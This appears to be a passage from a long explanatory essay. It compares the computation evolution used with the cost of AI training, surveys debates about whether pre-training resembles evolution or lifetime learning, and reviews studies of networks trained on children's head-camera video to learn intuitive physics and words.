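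*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft by Ahuja and Schmidt, estimates the total from energy. It converts the sunlight that reaches the Earth into computation at the efficiency of a human body or brain, and arrives at upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations, slightly below Cotra's estimate. These bounds are hard to trust. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts, a billion years of all the Earth's sunlight would power more than 10⁴⁷ operations. A bound near 10⁴⁰ therefore assumes that only about one part in ten million of the energy went into computing, and the result depends almost entirely on that fraction.

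### The missing environment

All these estimates leave out the animals' bodies and surroundings. Animals evolved in the real physical world, which a computer would have to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt originally planned to estimate how much computation this would take but found it difficult to make progress. If the simulation had to be accurate down to the smallest particles, replaying evolution would be hopeless. Building robots and letting them compete in the real world would avoid the simulation, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that this could again take millions of years, because the robots would have to live at ordinary speed.

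They think that a much simpler world would work, and perhaps work better, because engineers could design it to reward the abilities they want, such as abstract reasoning and general problem-solving, rather than fast instincts and excellent vision. That is reasonable if the goal is a machine that proves theorems, but it is less convincing for world knowledge. A creature that evolves among chess problems has no reason to learn that cups fall. Its world can leave out most of chemistry and all of astronomy, but it has to resemble the real world in whatever ways the creature is supposed to learn about.

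*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes how researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute tried evolution in a very simple world. Their agents live on a grid, which in one version is 1,024 squares on each side and holds 10,000 agents. A small neural network controls each agent, which must find food and water to survive. There is no reward signal and no training. Offspring inherit their parent's network with random changes, and agents that gather more resources leave more offspring.

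Where food and water were far apart, agents with a sense of direction evolved to travel from the sea to the land and back. Some populations evolved fighting. In small worlds these abilities sometimes died out through bad luck, while large populations had time to recover. The largest experiments had tens of thousands of agents and ran for millions of time steps. Aaron Walsman, who led the work, says that nobody yet knows whether something like an octopus or a bird would need a world the size of the Earth to evolve, or only a small, well-designed one. Travelling between food and water is much simpler than what those animals do, but the experiment shows that selection alone can produce purposeful movement on one graphics processor, in a world with hardly any physics.

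### Most of evolution's effort went elsewhere

Replaying evolution would also repeat much work unrelated to knowledge of the world. By Brooks's dates, about 3 billion of life's 3.5 billion years had passed before the first vertebrates. Much of that time went into developing the chemistry of cells, including the molecules that supply them with energy, which engineers can skip because computers run on electricity. Even today, single-celled organisms without a nucleus, which have no neurons, outnumber insects by more than 10¹¹ to one.

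Even among animals with brains, selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, and greater intelligence often doesn't. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. If most animals of a species die young, they have little time to benefit from learning, so a mutation that improves it will spread slowly or disappear. Much selection goes into contests such as the one between parasites and immune systems, where each side has to keep changing just to keep up with the other. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, since nothing records which ones have failed.

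The usual way of training a network gets far more guidance from each trial than natural selection does. In MacKay's model without sex, a generation of births and deaths adds about one bit of information to the genome. One training step for the digit-reading network described earlier calculates a separate adjustment for each of its 636,010 numbers. Not all of these adjustments are useful, and the method needs a loss that calculus can work on, which survival isn't. Where such a loss exists, training doesn't depend on chance improvements. A million years of selection therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of training.

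How much cheaper could a well-designed search be? Shulman and Bostrom say that the saving might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they have no good basis for choosing. Applied to the recalculated lower end of 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, the possibilities look like this:

- A saving of 5 orders leaves 3 × 10³⁶ operations, about ten billion times the extrapolated training runs of 2026.
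- A saving of 15 orders leaves 3 × 10²⁶, about the size of those runs.
- A saving of 25 orders leaves 3 × 10¹⁶, or three seconds on the K computer.

The break-even point is near the middle of the estimated range, so the calculation can't show whether a network has enough time to match evolution.

Engineers have quickly reduced the computation needed to train neural networks. Cotra based her forecast of this progress mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network fell 44-fold in seven years, and she adjusted the rate downwards. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that she settled on about 30 per cent a year, whereas efficiency at the frontier of AI improved by about 200 per cent a year, or threefold. At that rate, an improvement of 15 orders of magnitude would take 31 years. Nobody knows whether the rate could last that long, and efficiency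 gains in training ordinary networks may not carry over to an evolutionary search. But the gap between the forecast and the outcome shows that a careful estimate can be badly wrong when it assumes that methods will improve slowly.

### The selection effect

The hopeful argument has a different weakness. Its evidence that intelligence is not too hard to produce is that evolution produced it. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually have intelligent inhabitants. In the other, evolution needs extraordinary luck, and intelligence appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Either way, anyone able to ask how hard the task was lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so our own existence may not help us decide between the two.

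The same reasoning affects how much we can learn from the time evolution took. Brandon Carter, a physicist, pointed this out in 1983. Suppose that intelligence depends on one unlikely step, which has the same small chance of happening in any year and would take τ years on average. A planet stays habitable for T years. On the planets where the step happens in time, its average date is

τ − T / (e^(T/τ) − 1)

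Let T be 5 billion years. If the step takes 50 billion years on average, the few planets that succeed in time do so after an average of 2.46 billion years. If it takes 5 trillion, they do so after an average of 2.50 billion. Observers exist only on planets that succeeded, so they would see almost the same timing even if the step were a hundred times less likely. A much easier step, which takes half a billion years on average, usually happens early.

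Human intelligence appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, which suggests that it was not very easy to evolve. We can't infer much more from the date, because a long delay is consistent both with intelligence being moderately hard to evolve and with it almost never evolving.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation, and Shulman and Bostrom work through two rules. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all humans. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, because they make your existence less surprising.

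In their example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that your room is one of the first ten. On the Self-Sampling Assumption, everyone would be in such a room after heads but only 1 per cent would be after tails, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 0.01) = 100/101. On the Self-Indication Assumption, you begin by thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number cancels this, so the probability of heads is one half.

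The Self-Indication Assumption very strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. If intelligence arises on 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets when it evolves easily, there are that many times more observers, and almost no evidence about biology could outweigh such a factor. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology without biological evidence. The assumption also has the odd result that anyone who gives even a small chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of it. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the mere fact that we evolved doesn't favour either the view that intelligence evolves easily or the view that it rarely evolves.

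They look for abilities that evolved outside our own line of descent, since our existence does not guarantee those. Our last common ancestor with the octopus lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since separately evolved large brains, good memories and tool use. The ancestors of crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If such abilities required astonishing luck, we should not expect to find them in several separate lines on one planet.

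This evidence has limits. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, and that could have been the lucky step. The common ancestor may also have had some hidden feature that made later brains possible, just as it had the light-sensitive proteins that all animal eyes now use. And no other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, so the final stage could be very hard.

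For this question, though, octopuses and crows are quite good evidence, because much of world knowledge is about objects and space, and both animals deal with these well. Evolution seems to produce this part of world knowledge repeatedly once there are neurons. The human part, such as understanding why someone wants you to be careful with a cup, has only one known example.

### What does training correspond to?

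So far the comparison has assumed that training a network is like evolution. It could instead be like the learning a person does in a lifetime, in which case most of the figures above are irrelevant. Steven Byrnes argues for this view in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of things people can.) He matches the human genome to the training code that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning to the training itself, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained program. In his comparison, engineers take the place of evolution, so no algorithm corresponds to it.

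Byrnes thinks automated search is the wrong tool for designing a learning algorithm, though he doesn't claim it could never work. Automated search suits programs that run quickly, so that a computer can test them millions of times, and that are too complicated for people to write by hand, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may have to run for weeks on a supercomputer before anyone can tell how good it is, and it works by fairly simple principles, for instance that things are often made of other things. People invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves, just as they built aircraft by studying wings and air rather than by imitating evolution.

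Byrnes argues that evolution could have taken a long time to produce a technological civilisation even if learning algorithms are simple, because a good algorithm can still achieve little if its rewards, size or surroundings are wrong. Culture was a particular obstacle because early humans gained nothing from sharing ideas unless others were already listening, or from listening unless others were already sharing. Programmers can start with a world full of ideas. On this account, part of the delay came from circumstances that a modern network doesn't face, so the delay is weak evidence of how hard the learning algorithm was to find.

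Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, makes the other comparison. In *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he says he thinks of pre-training as "crappy evolution". Animals such as zebras are born with a great deal built in. Nobody knows how to run the process that produced them, but engineers can train a network to imitate documents from the internet, which gives it some built-in knowledge and ability before it learns by reinforcement. Karpathy says the resulting networks are a different kind of intelligence, more like ghosts than animals, because they come from imitating people rather than from evolution.

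Patel objected that, because of the genomic bottleneck, evolution must pass on something closer to an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, whereas pre-training gives the network knowledge directly. Karpathy partly agreed, but replied that pre-training also develops general procedures, such as the ability to continue a pattern the network has never seen before. He would like to keep these procedures and remove much of the knowledge, because he suspects that networks rely too much on what they remember.

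The clearest example of such a procedure is in-context learning. A trained language model given a few sentences that use an invented word can often use the word correctly, although none of its weights have changed. Patel suggests this is the real counterpart of learning within a lifetime, because pre-training shaped the ability, as evolution shaped ours, and the learning then happens by some other process. Karpathy thinks that process may not be so different from pre-training. Researchers have found signs that networks learning in context to fit a line to pairs of numbers do something like the ordinary training procedure inside their layers.

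In-context learning also counts against one of Byrnes's arguments, because an automated search produced a kind of learning algorithm that nobody had designed. Byrnes anticipated this objection. He grants that GPT-3 learns in a sense, but doubts that this is enough for general intelligence, because nothing it learns in a conversation is stored in its weights.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thinks Patel goes too far. He says that evolution does provide a lot of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it, using remarkably few bits, and that children learn some things, such as languages, so easily partly because their DNA prepares them for it. The burrowing mice and fearful rats support his view, but Patel's description fits humans better, because in humans the case for inherited machinery is stronger than the case for inherited knowledge.

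Patel's questions draw on the view of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who wants machines to learn from their own experience rather than from records of what people have said. As Patel presents the case, animals have to make sense of the world without labels or text, so an AI system should be able to do the same with its sensor data. Millions of years' worth of training on human documents would then be unnecessary.

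Karpathy would be delighted if a single algorithm could learn everything in this way, but he is not sure that one exists, and he denies that animals are examples of it. He thinks much of what looks like learning in a young animal is the brain maturing according to plan. This is a good objection to taking the zebra as a model, but a weaker one to Sutton's project, since engineers can build in machinery too. A system that learns from its own sensors, with a well-designed learning algorithm and sensible rewards, is very close to what Byrnes describes. It would start without content supplied by evolution, as human babies may largely do.

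Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, rejects both comparisons as they stand. When Patel raised them in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), he answered that pre-training is meant to fill the roles of both evolution and childhood but isn't much like either. He said that a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of a network's data and knows far less, but understands what they do know more deeply and avoids mistakes that AI systems make.

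| | In place of evolution | In place of learning in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Engineers who write the learning code | Training |
| Karpathy | Pre-training, in a crude form | Learning that follows pre-training |
| Patel | Pre-training, as far as it creates an ability to learn | In-context learning |
| Sutskever | Pre-training, in part | Pre-training, in part |

None of the four expects anyone to spend 10⁴¹ operations. If Byrnes is right, the relevant amount is closer to the 10²⁴ operations of a human lifetime. Training runs passed that amount years ago, and networks still need a better learning algorithm. If Karpathy is right, pre-training makes up for some of evolution's work by copying people who already have its results. Either way, developing such a network need not take as long as the nervous system took to evolve.

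### Sutskever's test

Sutskever also suggests a way to find out how much people owe to evolved knowledge. People learn from much less data than networks do, and one explanation is that evolution gave us a small amount of extremely useful information, which he calls a prior. He finds this quite plausible for vision, hearing and movement, because our ancestors needed these abilities for hundreds of millions of years. Robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of simulated practice, but it seems to him that we are far from being able to train one in the real world to pick up a new skill as fast as a person does.

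Sutskever treats driving as a mixed case. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they already have excellent eyesight. He remembers being able to recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, although a five-year-old has spent most of the time at home and seen little variety. He accepts that evolution may explain this too.

Computer programming and advanced mathematics are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. If people also learn these skills quickly and reliably, the reason cannot be an evolved prior for the particular skill. According to Sutskever, the better explanation is that people have better machine learning, meaning some general method of learning that current networks lack.

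Patel pointed out that models are already better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding, but he questioned whether they are also better at learning. The test depends on how well they learn, not on how good they finally become. Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Networks are an extreme version of the first student, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. High scores in mathematics therefore don't refute Sutskever if the networks needed vastly more examples than people do.

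The most natural reply to the test is that a new skill can use old brain circuits. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, yet reading regularly takes over much the same patch of the visual cortex in different people. That patch would otherwise help to recognise things such as faces and objects. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls this neuronal recycling. Mathematics could work similarly. If Spelke is right that babies are born with systems for number and space, a student of geometry already has something to build on. So when a skill is recent, we can conclude only that evolution did not prepare us for it directly.

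This reply weakens the test but doesn't invalidate it. A rough sense of how many berries are on a bush may help a child learn to count, but it doesn't contain the idea of a proof or a loop in a program. The brain must adapt the old circuit to its new use within a few years of schooling, and the further the new skill is from the old one, the more general learning must contribute. Sutskever could say that this ability to reuse circuits so freely is exactly what he means by better machine learning.

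Two other doubts seem more serious. People invented mathematics and programming languages, and over generations they kept the notations and teaching methods that others could learn, so it is not very surprising that human brains are suited to them. A fairer comparison would use a subject that nobody had adapted to human learners. It is also unclear whether people are reliably good at mathematics. Many still find it difficult after ten years of lessons, while almost everyone learns to pour tea. If ease of learning is the evidence, someone who believes in evolved priors would predict exactly this difference.

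Even a clear success for the test would show only what kind of thing evolution produced, not that evolution was unnecessary, because evolution produced the general learning method as well. If the main inheritance is one powerful method, engineers might find it without a long search, and Sutskever takes the existence of people as proof that it can be done. One possible obstacle he mentions is that human neurons may do more computing than we think. If so, the table's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second is too low, and networks have had less of an advantage over a human lifetime than it seems.

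Sutskever is also much more cautious about evolution than his conclusion about mathematics might suggest. His example of innate structure is emotion, and he describes a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still talk and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever compares emotions to a value function, the part of a learning system that estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something has gone wrong. Sutskever thinks evolution fixed much of the human value function in advance, and that this function works in so many situations because it is simple. He isn't sure a network could get the same thing from pre-training.

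The test is also least useful for the kind of knowledge at issue here. Knowledge of how objects, space and bodies behave belongs with vision and movement, where Sutskever himself finds the case for an evolved prior strong. People's ability to learn algebra well shows that they have a good general learning method, but a toddler's expectation that a cup will fall could come from that method, from the prior or from both. To separate the two, researchers would need a learner that has the method but not the prior and gets about as much experience as the toddler.

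## How much can a network learn from a child's amount of experience?

Networks trained on video from children's head cameras start from random weights, with no built-in knowledge of objects. The video shows roughly what a small child sees, though for far fewer hours. If the networks acquire a toddler's expectations about cups and tables, those expectations can be learned without an evolved prior.

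### How much a child receives

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has estimated how much data a child's eyes deliver. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, and if each carries about one byte per second, the brain receives 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

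LeCun compares the data a four-year-old has taken in through sight with the text used to train the largest language models. Both come to about 10¹⁴ bytes, so by this count children learn from a large amount of data, even before including their other senses.

Most of this data is redundant. A child who stares at a kitchen wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing from them. LeCun answers this objection by arguing that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, because a network can predict a hidden part of its data only if the visible parts carry information about it. He is right, but redundancy still makes the number of bytes a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Uncompressed colour video of only 256 by 256 pixels, at 30 frames a second, takes up 5.9 megabytes a second, about three times LeCun's figure for both eyes, though such a small picture surely doesn't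 show more than a child sees. Hours of experience are a cruder measure than bytes, but they are harder to misinterpret.

### Predicting a frame from a few patches

The best evidence that a network can learn a lot from a few hundred hours of video comes from the Zero-shot World Model (ZWM). In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained it on BabyView, 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 children. Most of the children were between five months and three years old, and about 100 hours come from older children in a preschool. At ten waking hours a day, 868 hours is about three months of experience, or 5 per cent of LeCun's 16,000 hours. For a stricter test, they used only the 132 hours from one child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months, which is about 13 days of waking experience.

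Training repeats these steps:

1. Take two frames from a video, between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart, and cut each into 1,024 small square patches.
2. Give the network the whole first frame and a random 10 per cent of the patches from the second.
3. Have the network predict the rest of the second frame.
4. Measure the squared difference between the predicted and the real pixels, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

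Suppose the frames show a cup sliding across a table. The few patches from the second frame don't show enough of the cup to redraw it, so the network has to take the cup's appearance from the first frame and infer its new position from the patches. If one patch shows a piece of the rim further to the left, the rest of the cup has probably moved left too, while the table has stayed where it was. To predict well, the network must therefore learn which parts of a picture move together.

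When Aw and colleagues revealed just 1 per cent of the second frame, or ten patches, the trained network's error on the hidden parts fell by 65 per cent compared with revealing nothing. With 10 per cent revealed, the error fell by 90 per cent.

### Reading out motion, depth and objects

The trained network only fills in pictures. To find out what else it has learned, the researchers run it with and without a small change to its input and compare the two predictions. These tests are "zero-shot", meaning that the weights stay fixed and the network gets no examples of the task.

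To measure motion, they paint a small white dot on the first frame, say on the handle of the cup. The two predictions of the second frame then differ most where the network has moved the dot, which shows where the handle has gone. They measure depth the same way, using two pictures taken at the same instant from slightly different positions, like the views from a person's two eyes. A nearby point shifts more between the pictures than a distant one, so the size of the shift shows which of two points is closer.

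To find an object, the researchers simulate pushing it. They copy one patch of the cup to a new position in the second frame and hold the corners of the picture fixed to signal that the camera hasn't moved. The network fills in the rest of the frame, and whatever moves with the patch counts as part of the same object. The researchers repeat this in eight directions and combine the results.

The last readout tests simple physics. In each pair of pictures, a hand moves one or two objects on a table, for instance by pushing one into another or pulling away an object's support. The researchers show the network where the hand ends up, and the network predicts what happens to the objects. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture.

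### How well it did

BabyZWM, the version trained on all 868 hours, comes in two sizes, with 170 million and 1 billion weights. The last column shows the best result from a system trained on labelled data for that task and given at most the same two frames.

| Task | BabyZWM, smaller | BabyZWM, larger | Best system trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding where a point moved between two frames of real video | 61.6% | 65.0% | 62.5% |
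| Judging which of two points is farther away | 94.2% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Outlining an object (1 is a perfect overlap) | 0.496 | 0.500 | 0.622 |
| Predicting what a hand does to objects | 94% | 95% | none exists |

The motion result is the most impressive, since the larger network beat systems designed and trained for this one task. (A specialised tracker given the whole video, including the frames in between, reaches 74.5 per cent.) The depth result needs more care because BabyZWM had two pictures, while the several systems it beat or equalled estimate depth from one. The one label-trained system that also had two pictures made no mistakes. The depth test is also small, and the two BabyZWM scores correspond to 97 and 92 correct answers out of 103.

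BabyZWM outlined objects about as well as Mask2Former, which scored 0.506 after training on a large set of labelled images. BabyZWM's lead over other networks trained without labels is small. DINOv3, which learns from single images, scored 0.484 with a much simpler readout after training on the same BabyView video.

The nearly perfect physics scores come from a lenient test, which a prediction can pass by moving the cup in roughly the right direction. Aw and colleagues, who designed the test themselves, also report a finer measure, the distance between where objects went and where the larger network predicted they would go. In pictures 256 pixels wide, the average error was 7 pixels when the hand moved an object directly and over 20 pixels when one object rested on another, so the network was noticeably worse at cases involving support.

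The comparison with V-JEPA 2 shows that how much a network gets from a child's experience depends heavily on its learning method. V-JEPA 2 is a network from Meta that predicts an abstract description of the hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels. The standard version, trained on more than a million hours of video, scored 96 per cent on the physics test. A version that Aw and colleagues trained on BabyView with the usual settings scored 37 per cent. They scored V-JEPA 2 differently from BabyZWM because it doesn't produce pictures, so the two networks' scores aren't strictly comparable, but the drop between the two versions of V-JEPA 2 is large.

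### One child, in order

The network trained on 132 hours from a single child performed about as well as BabyZWM on most tasks. This matters because each child learns only from their own experience, whereas a network trained on all 34 BabyView children is trained on data from many more homes than any toddler sees.

Children also can't shuffle their experience. Engineers normally shuffle training data, because a network that gets it in order tends to forget what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Aw and colleagues therefore trained networks once through the single child's video, in order of the child's age. They shuffled clips only within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day, the last as a rough imitation of sleep. These networks did about as well as the one trained on shuffled video.

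Aw and colleagues also tracked when each ability appeared in the smaller BabyZWM, measuring time by how much video it had processed. It made 80 per cent of its eventual progress on depth in the equivalent of about 4 days of waking experience, on the physics test in about 8, on motion in about 17 and on outlining objects in about 66. They say the order may partly reflect how hard the tests are, and nobody has yet given matching tests to infants. But a few days is a very short time to pick up simple regularities of support and pushing, which strengthens the empiricist reply to the infant experiments.

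### What the designers supplied

One essential feature of the design is the lopsided training task, which shows all of the first frame and little of the second. When the researchers hid 90 per cent of both frames instead, accuracy fell from 94 to 72 per cent on depth and from 62 to 54 per cent on motion, though the score for outlining objects barely fell. When they hid 45 per cent of both, which leaves as much visible in total as the normal design, the outlining score fell from 0.496 to 0.213.

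The other feature is the readout, a set of procedures that people wrote and that accounts for part of BabyZWM's success. A more common method tracks a point by finding the patch in the second frame that produces the most similar internal responses in the network. With this method, the same trained BabyZWM scored 53 per cent on motion instead of 62, and 0.417 on outlining objects.

Those procedures contain some knowledge of the world. The one for objects assumes that an object is whatever moves together, which is very close to the principle of cohesion in Spelke's core knowledge. The network learned which pixels in a picture would move together, but the designers decided that this was what "object" should mean. Aw and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest that evolution may have wired similar readouts into the brain, and note that such short programs would easily fit through the genomic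 bottleneck. They claim that the genome can supply a small scaffold of innate machinery while experience supplies the content.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, make a similar criticism of all networks that learn by observation. People have to choose the data, decide which part the network should predict from which, and adapt both choices to each kind of data, whereas a child does all this alone. The children in BabyView partly chose the data by turning their heads towards whatever interested them, but the network only received the resulting video.

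The most serious gap is object permanence. ZWM processes two frames less than half a second apart and has no memory of anything earlier, so it can't keep track of a box that has been behind a screen for several seconds. Aw and colleagues left permanence out of their physics test because they considered it mainly a test of memory. Separating the two is reasonable, but knowing that a cup is still in the closed cupboard is a large part of what people mean by knowledge of objects. The network also makes only one prediction at a time, so when several outcomes are possible, as when a cup might or might not tip over, it tends to produce a blurred average of them. It also has no words, so it can outline a cup but can't connect the outline with the word "cup".

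### Words from one child's camera

Vong and colleagues (2024) studied word learning in an earlier paper, *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They used 61 hours of head-camera video from one child aged 6 to 25 months, roughly 1 per cent of the child's waking hours in that period. They transcribed the speech in the recordings, about 37,500 utterances, and paired each utterance with frames from the same moment.

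The network turns a picture into one list of numbers and an utterance into another. Training makes the lists more similar when the picture and the utterance belong together and less similar when they don't. One pairing isn't enough to show what a word means, because an adult who says "ball" may be looking at a ball, a dog and a sofa. But over many pairings, "ball" occurs with balls more reliably than with anything else.

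In the main test, the network got a word and had to choose the matching picture from four taken from the child's video. It was right 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. It also did better than chance, though not nearly as well, when the pictures showed objects on plain backgrounds and the objects looked quite different from those in the child's home.

The result shows that a network can begin to connect words with things using a small part of one child's experience, without special rules for learning words. But the network received transcripts in which the words were already separated, while an infant has to find them in continuous sound. Most of the test words also named visible things, and choosing the right picture for a word is only the start of using it as a child soon does, such as saying "cup" to ask for one.

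### Networks that react to impossible events

ZWM's makers avoided testing object permanence. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested it in V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, using a method from infant research. They showed the model pairs of videos, one normal and one in which something impossible happens, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out.

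V-JEPA has an encoder, which turns video into an abstract description, and a predictor, which fills in the description of hidden parts. To test it, the researchers have it predict the description of the next frames, then measure how far the prediction is from the description of the real frames. A larger distance corresponds to a baby's longer look, so the network passes if the distance is greater for the impossible video than for the possible one.

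On the IntPhys test, V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98 per cent of the time. Untrained networks with the same design scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the ability came from training. V-JEPA scored 66 and 62 per cent on two harder tests. A network that predicts pixels and two large models that combine language and video did little better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues conclude that intuitive physics doesn't require hardwired core knowledge.

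They also reduced the training data to 128 hours of instructional videos from the internet, and the network still scored over 70 per cent on every property tested in IntPhys. The training still differed from a child's experience, because they kept the total amount of computation the same by repeating the clips until the network had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video. It went through each hour about 2,000 times, whereas a child sees each moment once, though the brain may replay some of it. Instructional videos also keep the important objects in view and well lit, which makes them much better organised than what a toddler's camera records.

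V-JEPA did well when an object vanished or changed shape, but in the two harder tests it scored close to chance when one object passed through another or two collided. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, that the three or four seconds of video the network processes at a time may be too short, or that a learner may have to handle objects to understand how they affect each other.

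### A harder test

Much of the same group then built a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which uses a video-game engine to make realistic scenes with shadows, cluttered backgrounds and moving cameras. The scenes test whether a network has learned that objects keep existing, keep their shape, move along unbroken paths and block one another. In a typical scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick obstacle on it. The ball can roll straight on only if the path is clear. Each scene has two possible and two impossible videos, arranged so that a network can't succeed by preferring one kind of movement.

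People judged 96 per cent of the videos correctly. V-JEPA 2 did best of the networks, with 57.5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from Google, got 56 per cent, and V-JEPA, which had almost perfect scores on the first IntPhys, got 54 per cent. These figures are on the high side, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. V-JEPA's near-perfect score on the earlier test evidently depended on its simple scenes, whereas a toddler's knowledge that objects persist has to work in cluttered everyday settings.

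In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) asked whether children's own video would help a network learn intuitive physics. They trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of recordings from three children aged 6 to 32 months, and compared it with three other networks on the IntPhys 2 benchmark.

| Network | Training video | Correct on IntPhys 2 |
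|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from three children | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | the same three children | 53% |
| V-JEPA, as trained by Garrido and colleagues | 128 hours of instructional video | 54% |

Su and colleagues infer that more or different video may not be enough, and that networks may also need information about the child's movements. But we can't learn much from the table about children's video in particular, because a test that every network fails can't show which training data is better. V-JEPA 2 had about 3,700 times as much video as the first network and also scored close to chance. The last network in the table had scored over 70 per cent on the first IntPhys. Training on the children's video might have produced a similar score there, but Su and colleagues do not report that comparison.

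The scoring method may also hide some of what a network has learned. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested V-JEPA 2 with a ball that falls towards either a solid platform or a hole. The ball should stop at the platform and fall through the hole, but in some trials it does the opposite. The network's prediction error was higher when the ball stopped, even over the platform, so the error depended on how the ball moved and not on whether that movement was possible. The authors work at a technology school and a high school, and others have yet to repeat the experiment, but the design is simple and the code is published.

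This fits the poor results on solid objects. It doesn't undermine V-JEPA's 98 per cent on the first IntPhys, because a network that merely found stopping harder to predict would get half of a balanced set of scenes wrong. Hristov and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's internal responses to the IntPhys 2 videos. It distinguished possible from impossible events 58 per cent of the time in scenes it hadn't seen, so the responses contained only a little information about physics.

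A more powerful readout may reveal more of what a network has learned. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA 2 scored 41 on IntPhys 2 with a simple readout and 78 with one that could compare different moments of the video. The score fell by 24 points when the frames were out of order. These readouts learned from labelled examples of the task, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table. ZWM's results also depended on how the researchers extracted information from the model.

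### Raising chicks and networks alike

All these networks receive only a small sample of what a child sees. Researchers can match a network's experience more closely to a chick's, because they can control what a chick sees from the moment it hatches. Justin Wood, a psychologist at Indiana University, described the method in *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations at the onset of visual object experience* (2013). The chicks hatched in darkness and were then moved to a chamber with screens on two walls. For their first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through a limited range of angles.

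Newly hatched chicks imprint on the first prominent moving thing they see, meaning they become attached to it and stay near it. After chicks had imprinted on an object, Wood showed them that object from a new angle on one screen and a strange object on the other. The chicks tended to stay near the familiar object, even when it looked very different from any view they had seen. So a chick can learn to recognise an object from new angles after seeing only one object in its life.

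In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) gave networks the same experience. They rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine, moved a simulated chick around in it, and recorded what it would have seen. They then trained vision transformers, which are general-purpose image networks with few built-in assumptions, to produce similar internal responses to pictures close together in time. This works because successive pictures usually show the same object from slightly different angles. The networks learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had.

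This is a cleaner comparison than any with children, since it matches the visual experience of animal and machine almost completely. It shows that this skill doesn't require innate knowledge of objects, but not whether chicks learn it in the same way. The researchers also had to train a classifier on the network's responses to find out what it had recognised, whereas a chick has an innate drive to walk over to its object.

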